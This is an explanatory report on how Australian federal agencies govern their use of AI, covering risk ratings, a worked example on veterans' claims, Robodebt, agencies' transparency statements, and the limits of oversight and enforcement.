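The full assessment takes the Ethics Principles one at a time.

- Section 5, fairness: the team defines what fairness means for its system and how it will measure it. Treating similar individuals alike can conflict with producing similar outcomes for different groups, so the team should explain how it balanced the two.
- Section 6, reliability and safety: this is the longest of these sections. The team explains why its data suit the task, how it will test the system and what result would be good enough. It also covers Indigenous data, bought-in models, pilots, monitoring, operator training and how to switch the system off.
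- Section 7, privacy and security: the team considers how the system will comply with the Australian Privacy Principles, the core rules of the Privacy Act. These apply to personal information that the AI infers as well as to what staff put in. A project with high privacy risk needs a separate privacy impact assessment.
- Section 8, transparency and explainability: the team should consult people inside and outside government, and consider publishing the purpose, data sources, risks and safeguards.
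- Section 9, contestability: people should keep the review rights they would have had if a human had made the decision. The Digital Transformation Agency also tells agencies to ensure that someone can answer questions in a court or tribunal about an action the AI took.
- Sections 10 to 12: these cover human-centred values, accountability, and a final review with next steps.

Section 6 includes advice on over-reliance, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output. Designers can build in reminders to check sources, or offer staff several options instead of one answer. The agency should then observe whether staff exercise judgement, because many agencies cite human oversight as their main safeguard, and officials who approve every output provide very little oversight.

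### What a rating leads to

Whatever the rating, the agency must monitor an in-scope use after deployment and re-validate the assessment when the system's scope, usage or operation changes materially. Further duties depend on the overall inherent rating.

| Inherent rating | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Low | May end the assessment at section 4, with the approving officer's agreement |
| Medium | Must complete the full assessment; should consider placing the use under a designated board or senior executive |
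| High | Must complete the full assessment; must report the use to the accountable official, with reasons, proposed safeguards and residual risks; must place it under a designated board or senior executive; once it decides to deploy, must report the use to the DTA and set up a review at least every 12 months |

The agency must review the system every year and report to the board or executive on whether the system works as intended and whether the agency is managing the risks effectively. These duties depend on the system's inherent rating, which measures its risk without safeguards. They apply even when the safeguards are good, because someone still needs to check that the safeguards work.

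No rating prohibits a use, so an agency may deploy even a high-risk system if it accepts the remaining risk and meets the duties in the table. In the pilot matrix, 11 of the 25 combinations give a medium rating. This rating adds paperwork but, unlike a high rating, does not require senior oversight, a report to the DTA or a fixed review date. Teams therefore have a reason to prefer "medium" in a close case, despite the instruction to round up.

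### A worked example: reading veterans' claims

The Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) decides claims for compensation and benefits from people who have served in the armed forces. In 2025 it had a caseload of 82,645, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims*. Claims had taken an average of 315 days to process before extra staff brought the figure down. Staff without medical training could spend days or weeks reading the documents for one claim, tagging PDFs by hand to record which parts of the body it concerned.

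#### The experiment

DVA first built a proof of concept called MyClaims on GovAI, a secure government platform for developing and testing AI. The tool picked out dates, body systems and body parts from medical documents and wrote a summary. The APS Academy's *Lunch and Learn* reports that DVA developed it with synthetic data, so the work put no veteran's records at risk.

MyClaims came before version 2.0 of the policy, but a similar project today would probably qualify for the exemption for early experiments. MyClaims could harm nobody and raised no obvious privacy risk. The case for an exemption would have weakened once DVA began planning a pilot, because DVA was then likely to proceed and the next stage would use real data. By then, the department's chief data officer was describing a feature to redact names from documents, and staff who were veterans had volunteered their old medical records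 for testing.

#### The pilot

The next stage was a Claims Document Reader, which appears to succeed MyClaims. The Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) reported in its statement of 1 April 2026 that a trial had begun, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. The pilot was still running at the end of October. DVA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* describes a tool that helps staff find, organise and review relevant information in claim documents. RSL Queensland, a veterans' organisation, supports the pilot, and participants give informed consent after learning what claims information the department may use.

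Some veterans may have confused the reader with a separate GovAI trial. In its April statement, preserved in ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, DVA listed that trial as supporting claim processing "without using veteran personal data". DVA gave no such assurance about the reader in the statement.

DVA's reader tool is in scope under the fourth criterion because medical information about a claimant is sensitive personal data. It is debatable whether the tool also meets the second criterion, material influence on administrative decisions. DVA says the tool gives no guidance on what a decision should be, and that staff assess the evidence directly without relying solely on what the tool has organised. But the order in which the tool presents pages can influence what staff notice, and if it misses a hearing test on page 340, a busy official may miss it too.

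DVA has not had to publish an impact assessment, so any rating here is hypothetical. For a small pilot, a team might rate the likelihood of a privacy breach as possible and its consequence as minor, which gives a medium rating and leads to a full assessment. The small number of participants is a valid reason to rate the consequence lower, because the rating should reflect the intended scope. It is less clear how to treat the consent process, but if DVA introduced it especially for the pilot, it is a new safeguard and should count only towards the residual risk. If DVA had not yet assessed the reader, it would have until 30 April 2027, the deadline for existing uses, to do so.

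#### A hypothetical live version

Suppose DVA used the reader for every claim, without asking each claimant for consent, and staff read its summary before opening the documents. DVA has announced no such plan. All the ratings in this table are hypothetical and use the pilot matrix.

| Risk | Likelihood | Consequence | Hypothetical rating | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to services | Unlikely | Minor | Low | Claimants apply in the same way as before |
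| Discrimination | Possible | Moderate | Medium | The reader may handle old handwritten records worse, which would disadvantage older veterans |
| Stereotyping | Rare | Minor | Low | The reader extracts facts and does not portray groups |
| Harm | Possible | Major | High | A missed record could lead to a wrong refusal and lasting distress |
| Privacy | Unlikely | Major | Medium | The files hold medical details about many people |
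| Security of data | Unlikely | Major | Medium | A breach would expose a large collection of sensitive records |
| Security of the system | Unlikely | Moderate | Medium | The platform relies on third-party models |
| Reputation | Possible | Moderate | Medium | Errors in veterans' claims attract public criticism |

The overall rating is high because one risk is high. If the team judged the harm from a missed record to be moderate instead of major, the overall rating would fall to medium, and the board, the report to the DTA and the yearly review would no longer be compulsory. The number of claims supports the higher rating. If the reader caused staff to miss an important record in 1% of 82,645 claims, the error would affect more than 800 people, many of them ill or injured.

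In the full assessment, the team could define fairness as finding relevant records equally well for older and younger veterans. It could test the AI reader on files that experienced staff had already read, and measure the share of relevant pages it found for each group. The team would need to set an acceptable share before the test. It should also compare the AI reader with human staff, since people miss things after days of reading.

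To prevent over-reliance, DVA could make the reader link every item in a summary to its source page. It could also have staff read a random sample of files in full and compare their findings with the summaries. The privacy section would cover the redaction feature, which removes names but leaves medical histories that might still identify someone. The pilot relies on consent, and the team would also need to establish a legal basis for using sensitive information without it.

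These measures might reduce the residual risk to medium or low. The duties for a high inherent rating would still apply, so DVA would have to report the reader to its accountable official and the DTA, have a board or senior executive oversee it, and review it at least once a year. DVA would also have to re-validate the assessment if it added a feature that recommended outcomes. It should also watch for changes made by others, such as a supplier's update to the underlying model.

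A recommendation feature would also raise the legal question in section 1. DVA currently classifies its AI uses as analytics and workplace productivity, so the part of the form on legal authority for automated decisions does not apply. DVA now promises in its statement that it "does not and will not use AI to make decisions". In earlier versions, it ruled this out only where there was no appropriate human oversight.

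### Where the definition stops

The reader is clearly AI. Older and simpler systems are harder to classify, and some of them affect people more directly. DVA's statement has a separate passage on "basic computer validation and task automation", which supports its staff and decision-makers. According to the statement, these activities are outside the AI policy and other arrangements govern them. ANU Cybernetics marks the passage as template language, which suggests that other agencies use much the same wording. The Australian Taxation Office likewise does not count its rules-based analytics as AI.

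It is not always clear whether an automated system counts as AI. DVA lists its Semantic Text Analysis tool as AI and describes it as an advanced form of keyword matching, but leaves its basic automation off the list. The OECD's explanatory memorandum on its definition of AI also counts some knowledge-based systems, which reason from facts and rules that people have written. An agency with a complex rules engine could therefore argue either way, and the agency itself initially decides.

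The exclusion is practical because government uses many fixed calculations, such as pension rates and late fees, and an AI assessment for each would distract from the few systems that need attention. Staff can also read a written rule and check it against the law, which they cannot do with the millions of numerical settings inside a trained model. The Digital Transformation Agency designed its tool to focus on AI-specific risks that existing approaches may not fully address.

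A readable rule can still be unlawful, which weakens this justification. The rule behind Australia's worst failure of automated government was both readable and unlawful.

### Would the policy have caught Robodebt?

From 2015 to 2019, the federal government ran a debt-recovery scheme commonly known as Robodebt. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the Tax Office, usually for a whole year. If the two did not match and the person gave no further details, the system spread the Tax Office figure evenly across the period and used the average to calculate an overpayment.

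In a hypothetical example of the error, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the Tax Office's annual figure of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 for each, including those when the student earned nothing. The student appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, and has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

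Using average annual income to claim debts was unlawful because social security law based entitlements on a person's actual income in particular fortnights. An annual average does not show what anyone earned in a given fortnight, so it could not by itself prove a debt. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a Federal Court case Deanna Amato brought over her own debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. The royal commission that reported in July 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

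The AI policy would not have covered Robodebt. Its central step was a division and a comparison that people had specified in advance. Under the usual reading of the definition, a system without inference is not AI, so the policy would not have required an impact assessment, a use case owner or an entry in the register. If a modern version used a trained model to choose whom to investigate, the policy would cover the model, but the agency could still treat the averaging that followed as ordinary automation.

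If the policy did extend to such systems, Robodebt would have met at least three of the scope criteria: harm, influence on administrative decisions and use of personal data. Its risk would have been rated high on almost any reading, since false debts were almost certain and affected hundreds of thousands of people. The agency would have had to put the scheme under a board or senior executive and review it every year. Testing the averages against a sample of real payslips would have exposed the error quickly.

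Even so, an assessment might not have stopped it. The legal question in section 1 is about the authority to automate a decision, and social security law already allowed computers to make decisions. The fault was in the calculation. The royal commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging proposal did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal went to Cabinet without that warning. Officials could leave such advice out of an assessment form too. An impact assessment is much less useful when officials know about a problem and want to go ahead than when they have overlooked it.

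### Other law on automated decisions

The government's best reply is that other laws cover automated systems whether or not they use AI. That is true, and it was also true of Robodebt. The debts were invalid under social security law from the beginning, and from 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected debts based on income averaging. But these rulings settled only individual cases, and the scheme continued until late 2019. Review after the event relies on people having the time and knowledge to challenge a decision, and many welfare recipients did not.

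From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must include information in its privacy policy about certain decisions that involve computer programs. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must set out the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved. It must also distinguish decisions the program makes alone from those in which it plays a substantial part.

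The law refers to a "computer program", not to AI, so it covers programs that follow fixed rules. It would have covered Robodebt, and it might cover DVA's reader if extracting the evidence for a claim is substantially and directly related to deciding it. But the duty is modest. An agency must put a general description in its privacy policy, which few people read. The duty does not entitle anyone to a notice or an explanation of their own case, or require the agency to check that its calculation is lawful before using it. A truthful entry about Robodebt might have helped welfare advocates learn earlier how the debts arose, but the agency could have published it and continued the scheme.

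The larger reform is the statutory framework for automated decision-making that the royal commission recommended. The commission wanted consistent legal rules, plain-language explanations for the public and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2024, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework that would cover everything from simple formulas to machine learning. That scope would include the systems that the AI policy's definition leaves out, and independent audits would address the problem of officials assessing their own projects.

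As of early December 2026, more than three years after the commission reported, the government is still developing the framework. Meanwhile, agencies that automate decisions with fixed rules can follow the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to good practice, which the DTA recommends but is not binding. They could also voluntarily complete the impact assessment tool for any system that decides what people receive or owe.

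## What must agencies tell the public, and how well do they do it?

The public learns how an agency uses AI mainly from its transparency statement, because the register of individual uses goes to the DTA and impact assessments can stay internal. The Standard for AI transparency statements sets the minimum content. In the current version, the Digital Transformation Agency requires each agency to:

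- explain why it does or does not use AI;
- classify its current use by pattern, such as image processing;
- classify its current use by domain, such as service delivery;
- state whether the public may interact directly with AI or its outputs, with a brief overview if so;
- state whether AI or its outputs may significantly affect the public, with a brief overview if so;
- outline how it monitors and maintains its systems;
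- describe the safeguards that protect staff and the public;
- summarise its compliance with the AI policy;
- give contact details for enquiries and safety concerns.

The agency must publish the statement on its public website and should link to it from the site's global menu, as it would to a privacy policy. The statement must use clear, plain language without technical jargon and show when the agency last updated it. The agency must review the statement every year and update it when the agency's approach changes significantly or anything else makes the statement materially inaccurate.

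Agencies must classify their AI use but don't have to list individual uses, and the classification reveals little about them. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* preserves a grid in which the workplace regulator marks where it uses AI. Under compliance and fraud detection, the entry for decision making and administrative action reads "Internal use". A reader can tell that AI plays some part in enforcement, but not whether it ranks complaints, drafts letters or selects employers to investigate.

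Researchers have mostly studied statements that agencies wrote under an earlier version of the standard. That version required agencies to classify uses where the public might interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, "without human review". The DTA has since split this into two questions and removed the condition about review. An agency must now disclose a significant effect even if an official checks every output, which is a clear improvement. The DTA also dropped a separate item on compliance with legislation, so agencies no longer have to address this in their statements, though they must still obey the law.

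### Who has published a statement?

The first deadline for publishing transparency statements was 28 February 2025, and 55 non-corporate entities met it, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. A few others didn't know about the requirement. The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that it did not reach a small number of entities until 26 March. These included the national accounting and auditing standards boards, which complied the next day. A year later, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) reported that all 94 agencies subject to the standard had published statements, and that 20 others had done so voluntarily.

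Researchers had found far more gaps only a few months earlier. In November 2025, a team from CSIRO and two universities looked for a statement on the website of every federal body they considered eligible (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*). They took 194 bodies from government directories and removed those in defence and intelligence, which left 174, and one more dropped out because of a restructure. Of the remaining 173, 101 had a statement and 72 did not.

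The policy did not bind all 174 bodies in Pan and colleagues' sample, so it would be wrong to conclude that about four in ten were in breach. Pan and colleagues describe their sample as non-corporate entities, the group that the policy binds, but there are only 106 of those. Department of Finance's *Flipchart of PGPA Act Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026) lists 197 federal bodies on 1 July 2026: 106 non-corporate entities, 74 corporate entities and 17 companies. At least 68 bodies in the sample must therefore have been corporate entities or companies, which have no duty to publish. The true number was probably higher, because some non-corporate bodies are exempt and two of the 106 were new on 1 July, as Department of Finance's *PGPA Act Flipchart and List* records.

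Therefore, not all of the 72 missing statements were breaches, and a second search suggests that few agencies breached the policy. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) collected 110 statements in the second half of 2025 and named 30 bodies that the policy might bind but for which the researchers could find no statement. The Finance list classifies 17 of those 30 as corporate entities, including the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which the researchers thought should be bound. Another 12, such as the Takeovers Panel and the Remuneration Tribunal, are not listed as separate entities. The policy does bind the remaining body, the Net Zero Economy Authority, and the DTA had a link to its statement by March 2026.

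The DTA's own figures also need some caution, because it evidently did not have a reliable list of the agencies its policy covered. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, it gave Weatherall and colleagues a list of 92 agencies, all of them compliant, which they understood to be every agency the DTA considered bound. The list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which had ceased operations in 2014 and for which the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement. It left out the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which the DTA now counts as bound.

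Some bodies can also comply fully with the policy without publishing a statement. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the national support scheme for people with disability, is exempt from publishing because it is a corporate entity. Weatherall and colleagues found no statement from it, and it was not among the voluntary publishers that the DTA listed in March. The Royal Australian Mint does have to publish a statement, although people who rely on the disability scheme probably have more at stake in that agency's use of AI than in the Mint's.

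Statements were also hard to find. Weatherall and colleagues found that very few agencies had linked to theirs from a global menu, and their first automated search retrieved the text of only 29. In February 2026 they recommended a single central list, and the DTA published one the next month. The list, Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), links to mandatory and voluntary statements separately. The DTA warns that it "does not validate or endorse individual statements", so inclusion shows only that an agency has published a statement.

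### What the statements cover

Pan and colleagues sorted the 2,923 sentences in their 101 statements into ten categories. The table shows the eight that correspond to requirements in the standard at the time.

| Subject | Share of statements that cover it | Average passages per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with rules | 100% | 8.2 |
| Date or frequency of updates | 98% | 3.0 |
| Contact details | 94% | 1.7 |
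| Monitoring measures | 92% | 3.6 |
| Patterns of use | 91% | 3.4 |
| Domains of use | 80% | 2.8 |
| Reasons for using AI | 79% | 1.7 |
| Effect on the public | 74% | 1.6 |

Most outside readers probably want to know about the effect on the public, but this topic ranks last both in the share of statements that address it and in the average number of passages about it. About 26 of the 101 statements did not address it, and agencies wrote on average five times as many passages about their compliance with rules. The share of statements is the better guide because the number of passages partly reflects how wordy an agency is, although the researchers acknowledge that sorting sentences involved some subjective judgement.

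Some statements cover a subject but tell the reader almost nothing about it. Weatherall and colleagues found that 19 of their 110 statements just repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording on public interaction. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it did not use AI in ways the public might "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, that its effects are minor, or that its effects are significant but a person is involved. The researchers blamed the standard for combining these possibilities and recommended separate questions. The DTA's new version of the standard includes two of the three questions they proposed, but omits the one that would have required agencies to identify any AI that makes decisions without a human.

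Five statements were so vague that Weatherall and colleagues could not tell whether the agency used AI. The eSafety Commissioner's office, for instance, wrote that it "may employ AI" in corporate work, which could describe current practice or a future plan. Other agencies put off giving details until their trials had finished, although the standard has no exception for trials. Agencies also leave out rules-based systems, which the policy's definition of AI excludes, even if a model originally derived the rules from data.

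#### Human oversight

Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to focus on what their AI does not do when they describe it. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, says that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision. Pan and colleagues found similar assurances throughout the social services sector, but agencies rarely explained how the human oversight worked.

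Unless an agency explains how its staff review AI output, the public cannot tell careful review from routine approval. Pan and colleagues identify review protocols and intervention rates as the missing details. If an agency published how often its staff changed or rejected the AI's output, outsiders would have some evidence of whether the reviews made a difference, though a low rate could mean either accurate AI or inattentive staff.

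In the sample that Weatherall and colleagues studied, 14 statements didn't mention human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI. A few agencies were much more open. IP Australia explained that a fully automated tool for checking trade marks interacts directly with the public, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics disclosed a public chatbot for its Census Test, both without having to reveal technical secrets.

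#### Borrowed systems

Many small agencies do not run their own technology. The Department of the Senate, the Department of the House of Representatives and the Parliamentary Budget Office rely on the Department of Parliamentary Services. Several independent health bodies use the health department's systems. Pan and colleagues point out that relying on a larger department gives small bodies its security and buying power.

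It also makes their statements harder to use. A small agency often refers to the larger department's policies, so a reader has to read both documents. Even then, the reader may learn which tools the department provides and how it secures them, but not how the small agency uses them.

The same difficulty arises with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many agencies, including the DTA, list as a main AI application. Workplace productivity was the most common type of use in the statements. Agencies that buy AI as part of their existing office software can rely on a large vendor's controls for data security and for the model itself. But those controls don't determine what staff ask the tool to do. An agency can describe both routine and sensitive tasks as workplace productivity, so a general statement doesn't let the public tell them apart.

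### How hard they are to read

The statements are short, with a median of 498 words. Pan and colleagues compared them with the privacy policies of 50 popular mobile apps, which had a median of 4,379 words. The statements were no easier to read than the policies, which scored almost the same on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. This scale uses the length of sentences and words to estimate the school grade a reader needs. The statements had a median score of 14.2, which corresponds to about two years of study after school.

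The scale does not measure meaning, and an agency can hardly avoid long words such as "artificial intelligence" in a statement about AI. The researchers therefore also used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to mark each statement against four criteria from the government's style manual. No statement passed on simple words, and only 5% passed on avoiding jargon and unexplained abbreviations. Just over half used personal pronouns such as "we" and "you" well, and every statement passed on inclusive language. The average score was 1.55 out of 4.

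The test was strict. GPT-5 treated "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic words and sometimes marked down abbreviations that were part of an official name. One experienced researcher checked its marks on ten statements, a small sample, and mostly agreed with them. The comparison with other government writing is more informative than the score itself. On the same test, 50 other documents from the same departments' websites, such as copyright and accessibility pages, averaged 1.84. Agencies' writing is generally hard for the public to follow, and their AI statements seem slightly worse than the rest.

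### What changed in 2026

Both studies describe the statements as they stood in 2025, and the APS AI Tracker shows how agencies have rewritten them since. Ben Swift of the Australian National University started the tracker on 11 November 2025, during the launch of the APS AI Plan. A program visits each statement every day, saves a copy and records any change in the wording (APS AI Tracker, *About this tracker*). Swift (2025, *APS AI Tracker*) points out that an agency that overwrites its page would otherwise leave no public record of what it had promised.

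The APS AI Tracker uses language models, several of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, to read the statements, and they sometimes make mistakes or miss things. On the page for the Department of Social Services, one entry records that in July the department removed a promise to set performance indicators for each AI use, but a list of current commitments further down the page still includes it. The summaries are useful for finding changes, but anyone relying on a particular summary should check it against the saved text.

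Social Services disclosed more with each major revision of its statement. In January it named its tools, including the transcription service Otter AI, and gave examples of what staff did with them. In July it added pilots of Microsoft Copilot and the transcription of telephone calls. In September it disclosed a tool that produces machine-readable text from scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme, which is for survivors of institutional child sexual abuse. Staff compare the text with the original before making any decision. This disclosure is useful because applicants can see where an error might enter the process and what the department does to catch it.

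The Department of Home Affairs replaced its February 2025 statement with a fuller one dated March 2026. The department now identifies SmartGate, the automated border gate, as the only AI the public deals with directly, and discloses that it uses AI to sort email. The APS AI Tracker also records a new commitment that no AI system will make administrative decisions about individuals without human review. The department gave little detail about that review, a weakness that Pan and colleagues also found elsewhere.

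The Australian Federal Police also became more specific about its use of AI. In 2025 the force wrote that it was "exploring opportunities to enrich data", a phrase Weatherall and colleagues could not interpret. By October 2026 it listed transcription, translation, object recognition, 3D mapping and limited use of a language model, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police*. The force still withholds detailed use cases to protect sensitive capabilities.

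Other agencies removed commitments. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* shows that in April 2026 the department dropped a promise that people contacting it would not deal with a chatbot. It also dropped its bans on fully automated AI outputs and on combining AI with existing automated decision programs. In their place, it stated that it did not use AI for automated decision-making. In October it changed this to say that AI does not make "final decisions", and disclosed that AI supports decision-making and administrative work in recruitment.

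The department's October statement is more informative than the one it replaced, and says that the department operates no AI service that interacts directly with the public. Nothing in the tracker's record suggests that the department introduced a chatbot between the two statements. But describing current practice is weaker than promising to maintain it, because the department could introduce such a service without breaking a commitment. The media regulator made a similar change in June, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*. It had committed not to plan AI for services that the public might interact with directly, and now says only that it "does not currently deploy" AI in such interactions.

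Some agencies also fell short of the basic rules. APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia* shows that the agency removed the contact point for questions about AI when it rewrote its statement in May. The dates on the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's statements are 14 months apart, although it must update them every year. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* shows that the privacy and freedom of information regulator disclosed in October that it now uses AI, but left "XXXXX" in place of the date of its last update.

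Much of the wording in agencies' statements also appears in other agencies' statements or in the DTA's template. APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* calculates how much of each statement has no such overlap, and in June it gave the federal health department a score of 0%. Shared wording makes statements easier to compare, but a statement with no original text is unlikely to explain much about a large health department's particular uses of AI.

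### Accountability or audit?

Pan and colleagues argue that the statements serve organisational accountability by showing who governs AI in an agency, which rules apply and what limits the agency sets. They do not accept the harshest reading of the evidence, that the statements are a paperwork exercise that lets agencies appear open while revealing little. In their view, the lack of technical detail is "not a failure" of the system, because the statements were not designed as technical audits, but agencies need separate ways to check that individual AI systems work.

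This is a fair answer to complaints about missing technical detail. A 500-word statement could not establish that a fraud model is accurate, and few members of the public could use the test results if it included them. But this doesn't answer the complaint that a quarter of the statements omitted the effect on the public, which the standard required and an agency can describe in a few plain sentences. The Digital Transformation Agency itself describes the statements as a way for people to understand how an agency's AI may affect them.

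Weatherall and colleagues want the next version of the policy to add a public list of AI uses to the central register, as some other governments have done. They found specific examples more useful than anything else in the statements. Agencies have to compile most of this information for their internal registers by 15 December 2026 anyway, so the main extra work would be deciding which entries to withhold for security or privacy reasons.

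## Who enforces the government policy, and should it become law?

The AI policy sets no penalty for an agency that breaks it. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises and coordinates, and most of its influence comes from information. For example, if an agency's register lists several in-scope uses but no assessments, the DTA can ask the accountable official why. It can also direct an agency to treat a use as in scope.

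Beyond that, the DTA has few options. The policy gives it no power to inspect a system, stop a deployment or overrule a risk rating. It can take a problem to an agency's executives or to ministers, who have the authority to insist on a fix. It has more influence over new spending, because it assesses major digital proposals before Cabinet decides whether to fund them. But an agency can buy or build many AI tools from its existing budget.

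The policy has some indirect legal support. The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act requires the head of a non-corporate entity to govern it in a way not inconsistent with government policy, so an agency head who ignored the AI policy could breach that duty. But ministers would probably treat a breach as a management or employment matter, and a person harmed by the agency's AI would find it hard to rely on the duty in court.

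Persuasion has worked for simple duties such as publishing a transparency statement, but anyone can check whether an agency has published one. It is much harder to tell from a register entry whether a team tested its model properly.

### The AI Review Committee

The government's main answer to this problem is a committee to examine high-risk AI uses. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Trust* chapter of the AI plan for the Australian Public Service (APS), experts from across the APS will sit on the committee and draw on guidance from bodies that oversee government administration, including the Information Commissioner, the Privacy Commissioner and the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

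The committee will give agencies advice and "non-binding recommendations". It may also study wider problems. For example, if a future central register showed a surge in the use of AI for employment decisions, the committee could give targeted advice on that use. After a serious incident, it will support the response and help make sure later proposals take account of the lessons.

This is a useful addition to self-assessment, because experts from other agencies have less at stake than the project team and may have seen the same product fail elsewhere. But they are still public servants reviewing other public servants, and the agency can reject their advice. The DTA's description of the committee mentions no duty to publish the advice or explain a refusal. Adding such a duty would take little effort and make the committee harder to ignore.

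Under the plan's timetable, the committee may not be fully running by 15 December, when the policy's main deadlines fall, and it could then face a backlog of high-risk uses.

### Checks from outside the executive

The Auditor-General, who reports to Parliament, is the outside official best placed to test whether agencies do what they say. The Auditor-General can demand documents, interview staff and choose what to audit without a minister's approval. In February 2025 the Auditor-General published an audit of AI governance at the Australian Taxation Office, which uses AI models for tasks such as deciding which tax returns to examine.

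The Auditor-General rated the Tax Office's arrangements as partly effective. The office had 43 AI models in production in May 2024, and about 32 of them (74%) did not have the completed data ethics assessments that its own rules required. The auditors also found weaknesses in how the office assigned responsibility for AI across the organisation and monitored models after deployment. The Tax Office agreed to all seven of their recommendations.

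The audit covered a period before the first version of the AI policy took effect, so it cannot show whether that policy works. But it found that the Tax Office, a large agency experienced with data and used to scrutiny, skipped most of the assessments its own rules required. This can happen when nobody outside an agency checks whether it follows its internal rules. Smaller agencies now have a similar duty under version 2.0, with fewer specialists.

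The Auditor-General completes only a few dozen performance audits a year across the whole of government, so an agency may go many years without one. Most of these audits have nothing to do with AI. The Auditor-General also cannot order an agency to change, although a critical report to Parliament is embarrassing and the public accounts committee can call officials to explain themselves.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about how agencies treat people, and can start an inquiry without a complaint. It can only make recommendations, and it depends on agencies to be candid. The royal commission on Robodebt found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office when it looked into the scheme.

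The Information Commissioner has stronger powers than the DTA because privacy law binds agencies directly. In 2021 the commissioner found that the Australian Federal Police had breached a binding privacy code by failing to assess the privacy risks before some staff tried Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on photographs collected from the internet. The commissioner ordered staff training and an independent review of the force's practices, which the DTA could not have done under the AI policy. The commissioner also reviews refusals under freedom of information law, which lets anyone request an agency's AI register or impact assessments, subject to exemptions.

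Courts can set aside unlawful decisions, but the AI policy isn't law, so a missing impact assessment would not normally make a decision invalid. Automation can also make it unclear whether there is a decision to review. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. The Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Some Acts avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, but there is no general rule that does so.

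These bodies can each deal with some failures, mostly after they happen, but none is responsible for routinely checking that agencies comply with the AI policy.

### When a supplier uses the AI

Agencies can also receive AI errors through contractors. In 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that helps apply penalties to jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

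Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work, and agreed in October to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, it is only partly reassuring, because the department had bought independent assurance about a system that affects people's income, and an outsider found the faults before the department did.

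The AI plan followed a month later. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) already had optional contract clauses requiring suppliers to get the buyer's approval to use AI. The plan goes further for the two government-wide supplier panels, where firms must declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The DTA also promised standard clauses stating that consultants and contractors remain fully responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they used generative AI.

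Under these rules, the department would have known to expect AI in the Deloitte report, so its staff might have checked the references. The department would also have had a clearer basis for demanding a refund, though it obtained a partial one without them. But someone still has to check the work after AI use is disclosed, and a department without the time or expertise to do a review itself may also be unable to check one. The simplest safeguard is to open a sample of the cited sources, which requires no new clause. The disclosure rule also applies only to the two panels, so for other purchases agencies will depend on the terms of the contract.

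### The case for a law

Parliamentary committees have twice urged the government to consider or introduce legislation that could affect how agencies use AI, taking a different approach each time.

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit looked at the public service itself. Its chair, Linda Burney, said governance frameworks had to deal with both the promise of AI and its "inherent and significant risks", according to Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025). The committee was concerned that oversight may not be keeping up with the technology and that many staff do not feel adequately trained to use it, according to a summary by APO, an online library of policy research.

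The committee asked the government to convene a working group within 12 months. As Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* sets out, the group was to consider:

- standalone legislation on AI and other emerging technologies;
- mandatory rules for their use across the public service;
- a ban on using AI for surveillance of public sector staff;
- clear thresholds for how far AI may take part in decisions;
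- who should enforce any new law or rules, and how.

The committee asked the government to consider a law, which is weaker than recommending that Parliament pass one. Version 2.0 of the AI policy has since added some of what the committee wanted, including mandatory governance rules and training. But the policy's requirements do not include the ban on staff surveillance or a limit on AI's role in decisions, and still no one enforces it.

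The committee's second, bolder recommendation was an Act to create a permanent joint committee on AI, which would report each year on how the federal government uses AI. The government would need the new committee's approval to make or change any rules or guidelines on AI in the public sector. Under the proposal, the DTA would have had to explain its 2026 rewrite of the transparency standard to members of Parliament before it took effect. The drawback is that even a minor technical correction might have to wait for the new committee to meet.

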